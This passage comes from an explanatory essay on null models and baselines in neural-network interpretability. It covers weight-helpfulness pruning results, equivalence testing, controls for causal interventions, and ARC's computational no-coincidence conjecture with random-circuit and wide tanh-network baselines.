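| 85% | 0.07 (rounded to 0.1 in their summary) | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level of pruning. Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Many of them matter a little. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, average helpfulness was positive for 48% and negative for about 40%, and the rest had no effect. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but their estimate doesn't account for how weights interact when many are removed together.

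These results weaken any claim about function that is based on weight size alone. Composition scores and normalised cuts both add up weight sizes, so a connection that never affects a prediction can count as much as one the model relies on. Comparison with a null model does not fix this. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" would still be harmful even if it were larger than any in a thousand shuffled networks.

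It is less clear how common interference is in large models. Calculating helpfulness takes a lot of compute even for this tiny model, with one layer and no normalisation. Turner and colleagues do note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights join features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

### When a pattern does not beat its baseline

Failing to reject a null is weak evidence that a structure is absent if the test would probably have missed it anyway. Suppose a real structure would raise a normally distributed test statistic by one standard deviation of its null distribution. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect the structure only 26% of the time. A researcher who was 50% confident that the structure existed should still be 44% confident after a negative result.

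To show that an effect is absent, a researcher has to decide how small an effect would be negligible and then show that the true effect is smaller. Turner and colleagues do this for helpfulness by choosing a band around zero. They call a weight "practically zero" only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies inside the band, helpful or harmful if the interval lies entirely outside, and uncertain if it crosses an edge. A standard significance test would group many of the uncertain weights with the practically zero ones as "not significant".

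The band also helps avoid the opposite mistake of treating a weight's effect as important because it is statistically significant. With a billion tokens of data, an effect can be significant and still far too small to matter. One of their yardsticks divides the 4.94-nat improvement evenly among all the virtual weights, which gives each about 0.000000015 nats.

### Can causal evidence replace a baseline?

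Sometimes a researcher can intervene on the network instead of using a null model. Turner and colleagues call helpfulness "close to a ground-truth measure" of a weight's functional importance. They use no randomised networks to establish this, because they only need to compare the model with and without the weight.

The case is stronger when an explanation makes a precise prediction. Suppose a researcher says in advance which of 4,096 tokens a model will predict after a particular change to its activations. If every token were equally likely, a guess would be right about once in 4,096 attempts, so a few correct predictions on new inputs would be convincing without a comparison to shuffled networks. This argument still relies on a baseline, but one that can be worked out by hand. Because tokens aren't equally likely, the baseline should be the accuracy of the best simple guess, such as always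 choosing the most common token.

The main objection is that interventions need controls too, which is why Xu ablated random heads from the same layers and Shi and colleagues tested random circuits. Removing OLMo's chosen first-layer heads showed that they mattered for the sequence task, but did not show that they mattered more than other heads.

A search for a circuit can also find components that produce the right output in a way the full model does not. Turner and colleagues cite Drori's finding that circuits from models trained to have few connections can be small and interpretable but unfaithful to the model's computation. A sensible control is to run the same search on a nonsensical task. If it also finds a small, accurate circuit for that task, accuracy is poor evidence that the original circuit reflects how the model works.

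Interventions can also miss parts that matter. In the "A or B" network of Méloux and colleagues, each node would have a helpfulness of zero because the other can compensate for its removal, but removing both would break the network.

Whether an intervention is enough evidence depends on the claim. The claim "Removing this head raises the loss" needs only a comparison with the intact model. The claim "This head specialises in copying names" implies that most other heads don't, so the researcher has to test some of them as well.

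### Making "surprising" precise

After rejecting a null, people often think that a result so unlikely must have an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks' behaviour, has tried to state this idea as a precise conjecture. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect there to be a reason.

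The conjecture concerns circuits in the computer scientist's sense, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit is reversible if every gate's input can be recovered from its output. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, and let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which takes a circuit *C* and a string π, such that:

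1. for every *C* with property *P*, some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π does.

"Polynomial" means that the running time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The string π acts as the explanation, and *V* checks it. Since *V* may accept up to 1% of random circuits, π only has to identify something unusual that could make the property hold, not prove that it does. If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers do not believe. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

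### The random baseline

The null model is a random reversible circuit. In Neyman's version, it has *n*² layers of *n* gates. Each gate applies a randomly chosen one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits, and the wiring between layers is also random.

To estimate how rare the property is, Neyman treats such a circuit as a random shuffling of all possible 3*n*-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none does is about

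(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so we would expect 1,024 hits. The probability of no hits is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

A coincidence also has to be surprising given how many chances it had to occur. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of something that happens 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 cases, so about ten of those cases should show it by chance, and none needs a special reason. The property *P* easily passes this test for larger circuits. For *n* = 20, Neyman's recipe can produce at most about 2^231,000 circuits, and the estimated chance that a given circuit has the property is about 1 in 2^1,500,000, so we would not expect even one to have it by chance.

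Yet some circuits do have this property. The simplest flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The estimate fails for this circuit because the circuit's structure, which is easy to describe, is nothing like a random shuffle.

ARC's first attempt at a conjecture failed because of a poor baseline. It used ordinary random circuits with a single output bit, and treated a circuit that outputs 1 for every input as a coincidence. But many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so this property is unsurprising. The conjecture was also too easy to satisfy, because *V* could try a few random inputs and check whether the output was always 1, without needing an explanation.

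### Wide neural networks as a baseline

Random logic circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. In sufficiently wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, correlations between outputs shrink exponentially with depth if and only if the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. The tanh function meets this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not.

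The proof follows the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. If it is *k* at one layer, at the next it is

E[σ(*z*₁)σ(*z*₂)] / E[σ(*z*)²]

where E is an average, *z* follows a standard bell curve, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ do too, with correlation *k*. For ReLU, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A random ReLU network therefore gives similar outputs for different inputs without any training. Subtracting about 0.40 from ReLU makes its average zero. Uncorrelated inputs then stay uncorrelated, and small correlations shrink by about 27% per layer.

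Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs, *n* outputs, layers of width *n* and a depth proportional to log *n*. The surprising property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose *n* values are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. Their independence result relies on an approximation for wide networks. They acknowledge that it is weaker than the result for reversible circuits, and that matching that result might take exponentially wide networks.

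As stated, however, the property is not rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output (a hit), so we would expect one hit per network. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no hits. *V* would have to accept all of these, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of random networks. One simple fix is to count an input as a hit if the first half of its outputs are negative. The expected number of hits is then 2^(n/2), so having none would be extremely unlikely.

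### Has anyone settled the conjecture?

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted ARC's conjecture by late 2026. ARC's blog had announced neither as of mid-November.

Refuting the conjecture would prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, *V* could check whether a circuit has the property without help from π, so it would accept every circuit that has it and almost no random ones, as the conjecture requires. P ≠ NP is still open, but *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers have long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

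Neyman suspects that the computational no-coincidence conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, a weaker version of the conjecture implies stronger ones.

The evidence so far is limited. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers report that small random circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it. That may not hold for large circuits. They also proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than expected, but consider that setting too simple to be informative. According to the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false. One commenter argues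 that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. Hilton's point about counting bits partly answers this objection, because the conjecture covers only coincidences too unlikely to occur by chance in any circuit.

ARC still relies on the general principle in its work on neural networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes methods that estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights and are accurate for most random networks. If a trained network's average behaviour is many standard deviations from such an estimate, ARC assumes that some structure in the network is responsible. How to find that structure remains unsolved, and Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.
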